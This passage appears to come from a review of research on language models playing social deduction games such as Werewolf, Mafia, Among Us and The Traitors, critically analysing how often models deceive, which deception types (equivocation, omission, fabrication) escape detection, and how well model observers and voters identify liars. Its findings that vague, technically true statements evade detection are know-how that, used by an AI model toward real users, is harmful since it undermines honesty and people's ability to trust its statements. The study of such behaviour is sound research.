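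The Doctor's figures are harder to interpret. Suspicion of the Doctor averaged 62.1% when its protection failed and 54.3% when it succeeded. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Doctor often has no public proof of success. But a successful Doctor usually still has a secret to keep, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding information. A failed protection also means that someone died, which may make players more suspicious of everybody. Checking this would require ratings of Villagers on the same mornings, which Agarwal and colleagues do not report. By the same arithmetic as for the Seer, the 54.3% figure would rest on only six or seven statements.

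*Triadic Werewolf* offers a larger comparison. It has no Seer, but its Doctor still has a role to hide. Pooling its three models and both experimental conditions gives these rates:

| Speaker's role | Statements | Speaker called it deceptive | Observers flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 2,111 | 3% | 19% |
| Doctor | 435 | 28% | 40% |
| Werewolf | 953 | 97% | 90% |

Observers flagged the Doctor about twice as often as Villagers, but less than half as often as Werewolves. The Doctor's rate was higher than the Villagers' in five of the six combinations of model and condition, and equal to it in the sixth. These games support the idea that a secret attracts suspicion, but they do not reproduce WOLF's finding that an honest player with a secret looks as guilty as a Werewolf.

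Observers also flagged more statements when players concealed more. DeepSeek's Doctors called 42–45% of their own statements deceptive, and observers flagged 56–57%. GPT-4.1's Doctors called only 7–18% deceptive, and observers flagged 10–25%. Because the same model played every seat, a broad definition of deception could raise both numbers. But that can't fully explain the pattern, since Llama's observers flagged Villagers more readily than DeepSeek's did but Doctors less.

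### Who suspects whom

At the end of each WOLF game, Agarwal and colleagues recorded how suspicious each role was of every other role. They left out ratings between players in the same role. The rows below are the roles being rated, and the columns are the roles rating them.

| Target | Rated by Villagers | Rated by Werewolves | Rated by the Seer | Rated by the Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | – | 50.9% | 49.8% | 56.4% |
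| Werewolf | 46.0% | – | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Seer | 53.7% | 52.7% | – | 52.2% |
| Doctor | 51.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% | – |

Villagers suspected Werewolves less than they suspected the Seer or the Doctor. Villagers start with four of the village side's six votes, and if each voted for the role it suspected most in this table, all four would vote for the Seer. The Doctor rated Werewolves as more suspicious than Villagers or the Seer. The Seer rated the Doctor as half a point more suspicious than the Werewolves, even though it can inspect a player every night.

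The Werewolves' ratings partly test whether players with special roles are suspected because they withhold information. Werewolves know that none of the players they rated is a Werewolf, so their suspicion should concern honesty, not allegiance. If they were detecting concealment, they should rate both the Seer and the Doctor as more suspicious than Villagers. They rated the Seer 1.8 points higher but the Doctor 1.1 points lower, which gives this explanation little support.

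Agarwal and colleagues misread one cell when they write that Werewolves rate each other at nearly 59%. The only matching figure, 58.7%, is the Doctor's suspicion of Werewolves. They also write that Villagers suspect Werewolves slightly more than they suspect one another, but give no figure for the latter.

### Are omissions easier to spot than fabrications?

Withholding can explain the suspicion only if observers react when a player leaves something out. Agarwal and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether they do. In their discussion, they write that omissions often escape notice because they resemble ordinary uncertainty, and that observers flag fabrications more reliably. But their results by type show that observers flag omissions more reliably than fabrications.

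| Speaker's label | Average share of observers flagging it | Average suspicion | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 57.5% | 61.9% | 129 |
| Truthful | 51.4% | 57.1% | 426 |
| Misdirection | 45.5% | 54.6% | 51 |
| Fabrication | 40.1% | 51.7% | 28 |
| Distortion | 35.5% | 50.3% | 76 |

Withholding information can explain why the Seer and the Doctor are suspected only if observers react to it. If the written account is right, observers mostly overlook what other players leave out, so these roles' silences should do them little harm and the suspicion needs another explanation. If the table is right, observers do react to omissions, and a Werewolf would be safer inventing a story than dodging a question.

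The table is the better evidence because it contains counts and ratings, but it isn't conclusive. Only 28 statements were fabrications, and the results are not broken down by both type and role. If Seers and Doctors produced many of the omissions, the high rate for omissions might reflect some other feature of how those roles speak. Observers also flagged truthful statements more often than distortions, misdirections or fabrications, so they were not simply responding to falsity. Perhaps listeners trust an invented story with details more than a vague but honest remark.

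*Triadic Werewolf* can't resolve the disagreement. It sorts the Jester's statements by type, but no model's Jester has both omissions and fabrications listed. Observers flagged 93–94% of DeepSeek's fabrications and 90% of GPT-4.1's omissions, though the GPT-4.1 figure is based on only five statements. The Jester was also trying to look guilty, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a careful liar would be caught.

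### Impostors who seldom lie outright

Honest players with secrets are harder to recognise when liars mostly avoid false claims. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Maria Milkowski and Tim Weninger found that liars seldom made such claims in 1,100 text-based games of Among Us. Llama 3.2 controlled every player. They ran 100 games in each of 11 set-ups, with four to eight players and different numbers of Impostors. When a player reported a body or called an emergency meeting, the survivors spoke for three rounds and then voted on whom to eject.

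The researchers had another model, Gemini, sort deceptive remarks into three types. Falsification means stating something the speaker knows to be false, such as a made-up alibi. Concealment means leaving out a relevant fact. Equivocation means using vague or noncommittal language that is technically true but misleading. One of their examples is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

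Of the Impostors' remarks that Gemini considered deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% were falsification and 0.7% were concealment. The remaining 6.0% were missing or impossible to classify.

In the Storage example, a Crewmate who walked past and noticed nothing could truthfully say the same thing. So could a cautious player who has seen something but wants to hear from the others first. Observers have no false claim to check, and the wording fits both an Impostor and an innocent player. In the researchers' breakdown by role, Gemini found that equivocation was the most common type for both Crewmates and Impostors.

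Vagueness did not noticeably help or hurt, and none of the three types predicted who won. Games with more ejections had more equivocation (correlation 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as Impostors becoming more evasive under pressure. Game length could produce the same correlation, because longer games leave room for more ejections and more remarks of every kind.

The low rate of outright lies should also be treated with caution. To check Gemini's labels, two people classified 50 remarks. They agreed with each other on 73% and with Gemini on 86%. But if only about 2% of deceptive remarks are outright lies, a sample of 50 would contain about one, so the check barely tests whether Gemini can recognise a lie. Recognising one is difficult anyway, because a false alibi can read just like a true one.

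The habit may also be specific to the model. DeepSeek's Jesters in *Triadic Werewolf* labelled about 62% of their statements as fabrications, while GPT-4.1 labelled none that way. In WOLF, 45% of the statements that speakers called deceptive were omissions and 10% were fabrications. Liars and cautious honest players should be hardest to tell apart in games where the liars prefer to be vague.

### False accusations against players and against statements

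When a Seer dodges a question and labels its own remark an omission, a flag against it counts as an error if researchers score by role, but as correct if they score by statement. The scoring method makes a large difference in WOLF. The first column below uses the flag rates by role from the start of this section, and the second uses the 1,711 judgments that Agarwal and colleagues scored against speakers' own labels.

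| | Scored by role | Scored by the speaker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements that count as deceptive | 23% | 72% |
| Deceptive statements flagged | 60% | 57% |
| Honest statements flagged | 54% | 44% |
| Flags that are wrong | 75% | 23% |
| Balanced accuracy | 53% | 57% |

Three in four flags are wrong when checked against the speaker's role, but fewer than one in four when checked against the speaker's label. Most of this difference arises because far more statements count as deceptive by label. Observers hardly look more skilled by that method, with balanced accuracy only four points higher.

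Villagers, Seers and Doctors made 250 of the 324 statements in the table by role. Observers' flags on them add up to about 136, counting a statement that half the observers flagged as half a flag. Judged by the speaker's role, all 136 flags are errors. But the speakers themselves labelled 179 of the 250 statements deceptive, so by their labels at most 71 flags can be wrong and at least 65 must be correct.

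The true number is probably higher. If observers flagged these statements at WOLF's overall rates, 57% of the deceptive ones and 44% of the honest ones, they would have made about 102 correct flags and 31 wrong ones, a total close to the actual 136. On this estimate, about three quarters of the apparent errors against honest players would not count as errors under the changed scoring.

However, a correct flag does not prove that the observer noticed anything. Flags placed at random on these players would be right 72% of the time, because the players labeled so many of their own statements deceptive. Some of those labels are doubtful, particularly the Villagers'.

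The Doctor in *Triadic Werewolf* shows the difference more clearly, because it labels far fewer of its statements deceptive. If statements are judged by the speaker's role, every flag against the Doctor is an error. But a little under half of those flags landed on statements that the Doctor itself called deceptive, according to an estimate based on the published accuracy, flag rates and self-label rates. If observers had flagged at random, the share would have been 28%.

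The estimates for each model point the same way:

| Model | Doctor's deceptive statements flagged | Doctor's honest statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | about 75% | about 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | about 45% | about 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 60% | about 33% |

Observers were considerably better than chance at noticing when the Doctor was hiding something, although they ran on the same model as the speaker and may have applied the same standard for what counts as hiding. A village that used their flags to choose whom to exile would still have voted out the Doctor, who was its ally.

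## Votes and accusations: how well players pick out the liar

An observer that votes has to act on its suspicions by naming one player, and a wrong vote can remove an ally. An observer that only rates statements can suspect several players at once, or give everyone a middling score, without consequence. Votes are therefore closer to the decisions that lie detection is useful for, but they are harder to interpret as a measure of how well an observer detects lies.

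A vote depends only on which player the voter suspects most. Suppose a Villager in an eight-player game of Werewolf always votes for its top suspect, and rates a Werewolf as more suspicious than an honest player 56.5% of the time. That is about as well as WOLF's players separated deceptive statements from honest ones. Under the bell-curve model used for WOLF, the Villager would vote for a Werewolf about 36% of the time, compared with 29% if it voted at random.

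Votes also depend on who argues well and who follows whom. A village may exile an innocent player because a skilful liar misled it, because the innocent player defended itself badly, or because voters joined a majority. Fu, in *Who's the Impostor?*, found signs of this in 90,720 games among nine models. Three of the four players in each game receive the same secret word and the fourth receives a related one. They describe their words and then vote on who has the odd one. Impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of games, depending on the model. A player's position in the network of votes best explained its influence. Models that recognised impostors more accurately tended to get better results (correlation 0.61), but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The large number of games doesn't help much here because the comparison is between only nine models.

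The accuracy of a random vote depends on the share of candidates who are liars, so percentages from different games are not directly comparable. Votes can also be less accurate than chance, and when they are, ignorance alone does not explain it.

### One decisive exchange: Mini-Mafia

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) simplify Mafia enough to separate some of these causes. Mini-Mafia has four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the program has the mafioso kill one villager and the detective investigate the mafioso. The three survivors talk for two rounds, in messages of at most 200 characters, and then vote without seeing each other's choices. The program breaks ties at random, and the town wins if the vote eliminates the mafioso.

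The detective knows who the mafioso is, but the remaining villager knows only that it is one of the other two players. If the mafioso and the detective vote for each other, the villager's vote decides the game, and a villager that guesses at random will be right half the time.

Ten models played 14,000 games, 100 in each of 140 line-ups. Costa and Vicente model the mafia's win rate, p, with three numbers. The mafioso's skill at deceiving is m, the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows is d, and the villager's sensitivity to the difference is v:

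logit(p) = v × (m − d)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when p is 50%, negative when p is lower and positive when p is higher.

The formula follows from a few assumptions. The result should depend only on the villager and on the gap between the other two players, x = m − d. The mafia should win half the time if that gap is zero, and also if the villager has no sensitivity at all (v = 0). A general formula in v and x, with terms up to the second order, is

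logit(p) = a + bv + cx + ev² + gvx + hx²

When x = 0, the logit must be zero for every v, so a, b and e are zero. When v = 0, the logit must be zero for every x, so c and h are zero. That leaves gvx, and we can choose units for v so that g = 1.

Suppose the detective is more convincing than the mafioso, with m − d = −1. If v = 0, the villager votes at random and the mafia wins 50% of games. If v = 1, the logit is −1 and the mafia wins 1 / (1 + e), or 27%, of games. If v = 2, the mafia wins 12%.

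But if the mafioso is more convincing by the same margin, the mafia wins 73% of games against the villager with v = 1 and 88% against the one with v = 2. Costa and Vicente call v detection, but it measures how strongly a villager responds to the better argument, whoever makes it. No value of v describes a perfect lie detector, who would vote to eliminate the mafioso even when the mafioso argued better.

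Grok 3 Mini, the strongest detector by this measure, was good at recognising a true accusation, but it did worse than guessing when the detective usually did not reveal its role. When Grok played both the villager and the mafioso, the town won 97 of 100 games with Claude Opus 4.1 as the detective and 28 with Llama 3.1 8B. In 69.9% of its games as detective, Llama never revealed its role. With Mistral 7B as villager and mafioso, the same change of detective reduced the town's wins less, from 66 to 26.

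Costa and Vicente tested the formula by fitting it to four fifths of the line-ups and predicting the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every line-up. The average squared error was 0.0073, equivalent to a typical miss of eight or nine percentage points. They report that this is 76.6% lower than the error from predicting 50% every time, which they give as 0.0312. But their raw results put that error at about 0.052. The 0.0312 figure matches the error from always predicting 35%, the mafia's average win rate, which is a more accurate baseline. The formula therefore explains about three quarters of the variation between line-ups, a better result than their description implies.

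### Which models voted correctly

Costa and Vicente report a detection accuracy of 85.7% for Grok 3 Mini and 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, which is no better than random voting. Their raw results allow a comparison of all ten models in every role. Each model played 500 games per role, 100 with each of five other models filling the two remaining seats. (A few of these games paired a model with itself.)

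| Model | Released | Town wins with it as villager | Mafia wins with it as mafioso | Town wins with it as detective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 2025 | 83.6% | 35.4% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 71.6% | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 71.4% | 39.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2025 | 62.6% | 32.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2025 | 59.0% | 25.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2025 | 57.8% | 28.4% | 74.0% |
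| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 57.6% | 21.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 56.0% | 19.6% | 22.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 55.6% | 26.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 54.4% | 35.6% | 70.8% |

Grok 3 Mini's lead as villager is too large to be due to chance, but the order at the bottom is much less certain. With 500 games per model, a gap of less than about six points could plausibly be chance, so these win rates don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4 is worse than the five models listed just above it. Six of the ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, won fewer than 60% of their games as villager.

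The win rates differ slightly from the two published accuracies, perhaps because of ties. If the three players each vote for a different person, the program picks one at random, and the town can win even if the villager voted for the detective. This happens in one of the published games.

### How a truthful detective gets voted out

In another published game, Claude Sonnet 4 plays the villager and GPT-5 Mini plays both the mafioso and the detective. In its first message, the detective says it investigated the mafioso and found it guilty. The villager asks why the detective chose that player. The mafioso calls the claim "suspiciously convenient" and argues that a real detective would not reveal itself so soon. In its last message, the villager writes that it is "leaning toward believing" the detective, but it then votes the detective out, and the mafia wins.

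The villager voted wrongly, although a suspicion score based on its last message would have been correct. It had good reason to trust the detective, because the mafioso never claimed to be the detective. The two likely explanations were that the accuser was the detective, or that the real detective had died in the night and the accuser was a mafioso pretending to be one. Before anyone spoke, these were equally likely. If real detectives always speak up and half of all mafiosi would try this bluff, the chance that the accusation is true is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%.

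DeepSeek V3.1, playing the villager in a different game, believed a more active lie. After the detective accused the mafioso, the mafioso claimed to be the real detective and said it had investigated the villager and found it innocent. The villager knew it was innocent, so it took this as confirmation that the mafioso was the detective and voted out the real one. But a lone mafioso knows that everyone else is innocent, so it could have made this claim without investigating anyone.

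Honest players can also be voted out because they express themselves badly. Claude Sonnet 4 voted out a detective played by Mistral 7B after the detective referred to itself in the third person. Mistral had named the right suspect, but it asked for more evidence instead of mentioning its investigation, so its accusation sounded like a guess. Costa and Vicente selected this game and the DeepSeek one for entertainment, so the two games don't show how often such mistakes occur.

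Costa and Vicente caution that Mini-Mafia is simpler than the real game, because nobody chooses a target at night and players have little time to revise their beliefs. At least two of the three survivors were the same model in every line-up, so the formula is untested on three different models. It is also least accurate when it predicts many mafia wins, because the gap between m and d is then large and the omitted higher-order terms matter more.

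The rankings also depend on the instructions. When Costa and Vicente replaced the detailed rules with a very short prompt, the models' deception scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the original scores. They did not repeat this test for detection. A player's name made a small difference, with players called Bob winning 56.0% of their games and players called Diana 53.8%. Speaking last had a larger effect, for both mafiosi and detectives.

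### Voting worse than chance: The Traitors

A larger game gives voters more suspects and more chances to follow each other's votes. In *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), three traitors who know each other play against seven faithful players who know only their own roles. Each night the traitors privately agree on a faithful player to remove. Each day the survivors talk and vote someone out, and the program reveals that player's role. The traitors win once they equal or outnumber the faithful. Each player keeps a written memory of events, suspicions and alliances.

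Curvo ran ten games with each of three models, and the same model played all ten seats.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | May 2024 | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Faithful players' votes that named a traitor | 10% | 55% | 56% |
| Traitors who survived to the end | 93% | 33% | 33% |
| Faithful players' votes for their group's most popular target | 58% | 73% | 83% |

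At the first vote, one faithful player is already gone, and each of the six who remain chooses among eight other players, three of them traitors. A random vote would name a traitor 37.5% of the time. On the second day, this rate falls to 33% if the first vote removed a traitor and rises to 50% if it removed a faithful player.

GPT-4o's faithful players therefore did far worse than players who had no idea who was lying. Something was drawing their votes towards innocent players. The traitors may have persuaded them to vote that way, or the faithful players may have shared a mistaken idea of how a traitor behaves, which could have led them to vote this badly without much help from the traitors.

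The other two models' rates, 55% and 56%, are much higher but uncertain, because the results varied widely from game to game. DeepSeek-V3's rate had a standard deviation of 33 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 24 points over ten games. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 80%, a range that includes chance.

Group voting helps to explain this spread. DeepSeek-V3's faithful players gave 83% of their votes to the group's favourite target, so most of them tended to be right or wrong together. Curvo observes that few faithful players identified a traitor on their own while the group chose someone else, and infers that detection comes more from collective reasoning than from individual insight. But the group's favourite target received 89% of DeepSeek-V3's correct faithful votes, compared with 83% of all its faithful votes, so there is little sign that following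 the group made a vote more accurate.

Curvo's deception effectiveness score also conflicts with the other published measures. It is the share of rounds in which the players remove a faithful player and every traitor has voted for that player. All three models score 1.00. That cannot be right if the players voted out two thirds of the traitors in the DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini games, unless the calculation skipped the rounds in which they voted out a traitor.

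Curvo suggests from these results that deception skills may grow faster than detection skills as models advance. GPT-4o's traitors nearly always survived, and its faithful players were easily fooled. But GPT-4o's faithful players faced only GPT-4o's traitors, so either very persuasive liars or very gullible listeners could have produced these results. In Mini-Mafia's terms, games of this kind give a single value of v × (m − d) for each model, and playing more of them would not separate v, m and d.

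Games that mix models could show whether GPT-4o is poor at detecting lies or unusually good at telling them. If GPT-4o's faithful players still named a traitor only 10% of the time when DeepSeek-V3 played the traitors, the problem would be poor detection. If the rate rose to about 55%, GPT-4o's skill at lying would be the more likely explanation.

Of the three models, only GPT-4o supports the claim about more advanced models. DeepSeek-V3, the newest, did not show GPT-4o's pattern, and its rates were almost identical to GPT-4o-mini's. Curvo also describes the findings as preliminary, notes that they include no human comparison, and warns that deliberate misdirection can be hard to tell apart from poor reasoning.

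### Mixed opponents and a choice of sides: LieCraft

In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 five-player games among 12 models released in 2024 and 2025. Every player in a game was a different model, which avoided the problem of models playing only themselves. Players could also choose whether to deceive. At the start of each of three missions, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps the mission, or a defector, who tries to sabotage it. Only defectors learn which side everyone else chose.

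During a mission, players take turns choosing a card from a shared hand. The game then reveals the played cards in random order, so players can see that someone played a harmful card but not who. Even an honest player may have no helpful card to play, which gives defectors an excuse. The players discuss what happened, then name a suspect or nobody. Only cooperators' votes count, and an accusation succeeds if most of them agree. The same rules appear in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company.

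The researchers score each cooperator's accusation by how hard the defector was to find. With four other players, d of whom are defectors, a correct accusation earns 4/d points, a wrong one loses 1 + d/4, and accusing nobody earns 1 − d/2. With one defector, these come to +4, −1.25 and +0.5. If the accuser is right with probability q, its expected score is

4q − 1.25 × (1 − q) = 5.25q − 1.25

This exceeds the 0.5 points for accusing nobody when q is above 1.75/5.25, or one in three. A random accusation has only a one-in-four chance of being right, so a cooperator with no information should stay silent. The next table gives the same calculation for more defectors.

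| Defectors among the four others | Correct accusation | Wrong accusation | No accusation | Accusing pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Chance for a random accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −1.25 | +0.5 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | +2 | −1.5 | 0 | 43% | 50% |
| 3 | +1.33 | −1.75 | −0.5 | 41% | 75% |

With two or three defectors, even a random accusation scores better on average than silence, so the score favours models that accuse readily, whether or not they can identify the defectors.

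The players were also earning points under different rules from the researchers' scale. In the researchers' example, the game awards 5 points for catching a defector, takes away 5 for accusing a cooperator, and awards nothing if nobody is accused. Accusing someone is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A cooperator that was 40% sure who the only defector was would be right to stay silent in the game, but would lose points on the researchers' scale.

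The 12 models' average accusation scores ranged from roughly 1.1 to 1.7. Neither silence nor random accusation can average more than 1 point, so every model apparently did better than either. But the averages don't convert into a percentage of correct accusations, because the number of defectors varied. They also don't isolate lie detection, because a cooperator can work out a good deal from the cards it receives and passes on, even if it ignores everything the others say.

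Olson and colleagues found that the better accusers were also the better saboteurs, the opposite of GPT-4o's pattern in The Traitors. They conclude that the two abilities develop together. In The Traitors, a model's failure to detect lies automatically raised its own score for lying. This was not automatic in Olson's games, because the models faced a changing mix of opponents.

The link is still uncertain, because players chose their own roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best accusation score, but only cooperators receive that score, and it cooperated in only 20% of missions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest sabotage rate, at a little under half, but it defected in only 5% of missions. Each model played at least 300 games, or 900 missions, so Claude may have defected in as few as about 45 missions, which would give its sabotage rate a margin of error of about 15 points.

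Claude rarely defected, and nearly all of its defections came from two settings: the fantasy quest, which most resembles an ordinary game, and a crime setting with the moral roles reversed, where the defector sides with undercover police. Its success in those two settings may not carry over to the other eight. Olson and colleagues report no correlation coefficient for the link between accusing and sabotage, and general skill at the card game could have improved both.

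### Does deception grow faster than detection?

Even if models that lie better also detect lies better, Curvo's claim could still hold, because lying could improve faster than detection. Testing the claim requires having weaker and stronger models play both roles against the same opponents. Mini-Mafia comes closest, because its raw results cover three small models from 2023 and 2024 and seven more models from 2025.

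| Role | Average win rate, three small models from 2023–24 | Average win rate, seven models from 2025 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafioso | 22.4% | 33.5% | 11 |
| Villager | 56.4% | 65.8% | 9 |
| Detective | 41.1% | 70.2% | 29 |

The newer models improved about equally at detecting lies and at deceiving. Villagers had less room to improve, because a villager that guesses wins about half its games. The largest gain was in convincing others of the truth, though part of it comes from Llama's tendency to hide its investigation. Excluding Llama, the gain for detectives is 20 points.

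Models that won more games as mafioso also tended to win more as villager, with a correlation of 0.63 across the ten models. Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest exception, with the third-highest win rate as mafioso and the lowest as villager, a profile similar to the one Curvo describes for GPT-4o. Some models may well lie better than they detect lies, but these results do not suggest that the gap widens as models improve.

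A small Werewolf tournament run by the French start-up Foaster.ai also had a model that was strong on both sides. According to the technology news site The Decoder, seven models played 210 six-player games, each with two werewolves. GPT-5, released in August 2025, won 96.7% of its games. Since the models played both sides equally often, it must have won at least 93% of its games as a villager. As a werewolf, it successfully manipulated the village 93% of the time.

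Gemini 2.5 Pro came second overall and did especially well as a villager, but its manipulation rate on the first day was only 60%. This is the reverse of the pattern Curvo reports for GPT-4o. However, each pair of models played each other in only a few games, and a village can win because its Seer finds a werewolf, even if no one notices a lie.

Newer models show the same link between roles in a game where talk matters less. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that can process images in a version of Among Us built in Minecraft, with two Impostors and six Crewmates. The models ranged from GPT-4.1-mini (2025) to several released in 2026, such as Kimi-K2.5 and Gemma 4. Every model played Impostor against every model as Crewmates, for 1,152 games in total. The models' win rates as Impostor and as Crewmates had a correlation of 0.71.

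Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, and they usually won this way. In a separate set of 192 games with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, Crewmates won 105 times, only seven of them by voting out the Impostors. GPT-4.1-mini's Crewmates won 55 games, none by a vote.

Across the same 192 games, Impostors won more often when they made more kills that took possible witnesses into account (correlation 0.43), but the number of alibis they invented was almost unrelated to winning (−0.02). The correlation of 0.71 may therefore come mainly from skill at moving around the map, completing tasks and choosing when to kill, rather than from a link between telling lies and detecting them.

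## Models that read the transcript without playing

Players judge each other while trying to survive. A Villager may hide a suspicion to avoid becoming the next victim, or vote with a majority it doubts, and any question it asks changes the conversation it is judging. A model that only reads the transcript has no role to protect and can't question the players or otherwise affect what they say. This makes it easier to trace its mistakes to the evidence in the transcript or to how it read that evidence. Researchers can also have several models judge the same transcript.

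The reader also loses some information. A Villager at least knows that it is innocent itself, and it can press a suspect for details.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models read part of a transcript and predicted the players' hidden roles or teams. Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek models improved at this after further training that rewarded correct predictions, while training on the outcomes of whole games gave noisy results. Winning depends on several skills at once, so game results may not clearly show improvement in any one of them, including reading the transcript.

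### Guessing the side from a single speech

Cui and colleagues gave each reader model a single speech, without the debate around it. The 5,404 usable speeches came from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. Each game had three ordinary wolves, a wolf king who can shoot someone when he dies, four villagers and four special roles.

The test used 480 speeches, with 20 by ordinary wolves and 20 by ordinary villagers from each of the 12 models, so guessing would score 50%. Before judging a speech, the reader learned which model had produced it and saw two labelled examples from each side, taken from that model's other games.

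| Reader | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with two examples per side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.9% | 68.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.8% | 70.2% |

Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so readers with similar scores can't be ranked. All five beat guessing once they had examples. Only the runs with two examples are known to have used the same 480 speeches, so the gains between the columns are less certain.

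We can calculate from the published recall and accuracy that GPT-oss flagged 35 of 240 wolf speeches and 13 of 240 villager speeches without examples. With two examples per side, it flagged 99 and 47. Its AUC would rise only from about 0.65 to 0.67 under the bell-curve model used for WOLF. The examples seem to have lowered GPT-oss's threshold for accusing players more than they improved its ability to tell wolves from villagers.

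Examples from the same model may still matter a good deal, because each model has its own speech habits. Cui and colleagues trained simple word-based classifiers on one model's speeches at a time and tested them on the other models' speeches. The classifiers' average accuracy was 52.7%, close to guessing. A player facing an unfamiliar opponent would have no labelled examples of how that opponent talks when playing a wolf.

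### Recognising a job instead of a lie

A different classifier, which used short strings of characters, separated the wolf side from everyone else with 85.7% accuracy. That would be an impressive result for a lie detector, but the same method separated the village's own special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy. Both of those groups are on the honest side, so recognising a player's job (the role-topic confound) can be enough for a high score. (Speeches from one game could appear in both the training and the test data, which probably raised both figures.)

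The readers' test leaves out the special roles, and also the wolf king because he often pretends to have one. The remaining wolves still differ from villagers because they know who their partners are, want a different result, and in some cases falsely claim a special role. Nobody checked whether any speech was true. A reader could identify a wolf who said only accurate things but seemed to know too much.

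The differences in wording are small. Cui and colleagues counted words from 12 categories and adjusted for the model and the length of the speech. Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty, by 0.74 and 0.72 dictionary hits per 1,000 words, though the two increases could come from different speeches. Confidence is therefore a poor clue. Before adjustment, a random wolf speech scored higher on certainty than a random villager speech only 52% of the time, counting ties as half.

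Emotional emphasis looked more promising, at 57%, but that result depends on one of the category's 13 keywords, the Chinese word *tai* ("too"). The adjusted difference between wolves and villagers is 0.139 hits per 100 words with *tai* and 0.002 without it. Removing any other keyword barely changes the result. One wolf used *tai* to call two matching inspection reports too much of a coincidence, a villager used it to call a vote too absurd, and another wolf used it in a phrase meaning "does not really support". None of these uses shows that the speaker was agitated.

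Three human readers rated 392 speeches on scales from 0 to 3 without knowing the speakers' roles. They rated wolves 0.42 points higher than villagers for over-explaining themselves and 0.32 points higher for trying to appear trustworthy. They also rated wolves as slightly more emotional, but their ratings correlated at only 0.16 with the word counts. They found no clear difference in unsupported confidence, although wolves used more words of certainty.

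Cui and colleagues took 200 moments when a villager had spoken and had six models write new speeches for those moments, both as a villager and as a wolf imitating a villager. The wolf speeches contained 0.164 more certainty hits per 100 words. Both versions followed the same conversation, so the difference can't come from wolves facing more accusations. But it could come from the instruction to imitate someone, because the prompt changed the speaker's identity and task together. The extra emotional emphasis again disappeared without *tai*.

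### Are models better liars than people?

A model that reads a whole game can compare a player's claims with that player's votes and with later events. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis used this task to compare how well models and people lie. They ran 35 games of Mafia, each with ten GPT-4o players, two of them mafia, and took 28 human games with similar rules from an earlier collection. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day, with the roles of exiled players removed, and named two suspects.

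| Transcript up to | Games between models: at least one mafia member named | Games between people: at least one mafia member named |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All readings | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Chance | 37.8% | 40.3% |

GPT-4-Turbo named both mafia members 8.1% of the time when it read transcripts of games played by models and 12.6% of the time when it read transcripts of games played by people, compared with about 2 to 3% by chance. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people in such games and that this holds on every day, but on day 4 the mafia were easier to find in the models' games.

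The overall gap is also small, at 6.3 points. Chance is higher for the human games because they had fewer players on average, and subtracting it reduces the gap to 3.8 points. The margin of error would be about 14 points if all 198 readings were independent, but it is probably wider because GPT-4-Turbo read the same 63 games up to four times each. The study reports no significance test.

The chance rates are also too low because they include everyone who started the game as a possible pick. The mafia never kill each other at night, so a reader can rule out each night's victim. In a ten-player game, this raises the chance of guessing at least one mafia member to 42% after one night, 46% after two and 52% after three. Averaged over the readings of the models' games, chance is about 43%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore beat guessing by about ten points, not 15.

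GPT-4-Turbo may also have had more trouble with the models' games because they were much longer, averaging about 29,500 words compared with about 430 for the human games. Kao and colleagues argue that length was not the problem, since accuracy rose as the transcripts grew. But each extra day also added votes and deaths, and that information could have raised accuracy by more than the extra text lowered it.

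Even if the gap were reliable, it would only show how well GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, could identify the mafia. Newer models might catch more of the mafia in both sets of games, and might improve more on one set than on the other. Until someone repeats the test with them, "harder for GPT-4-Turbo to identify" is a safer description than "better at lying".

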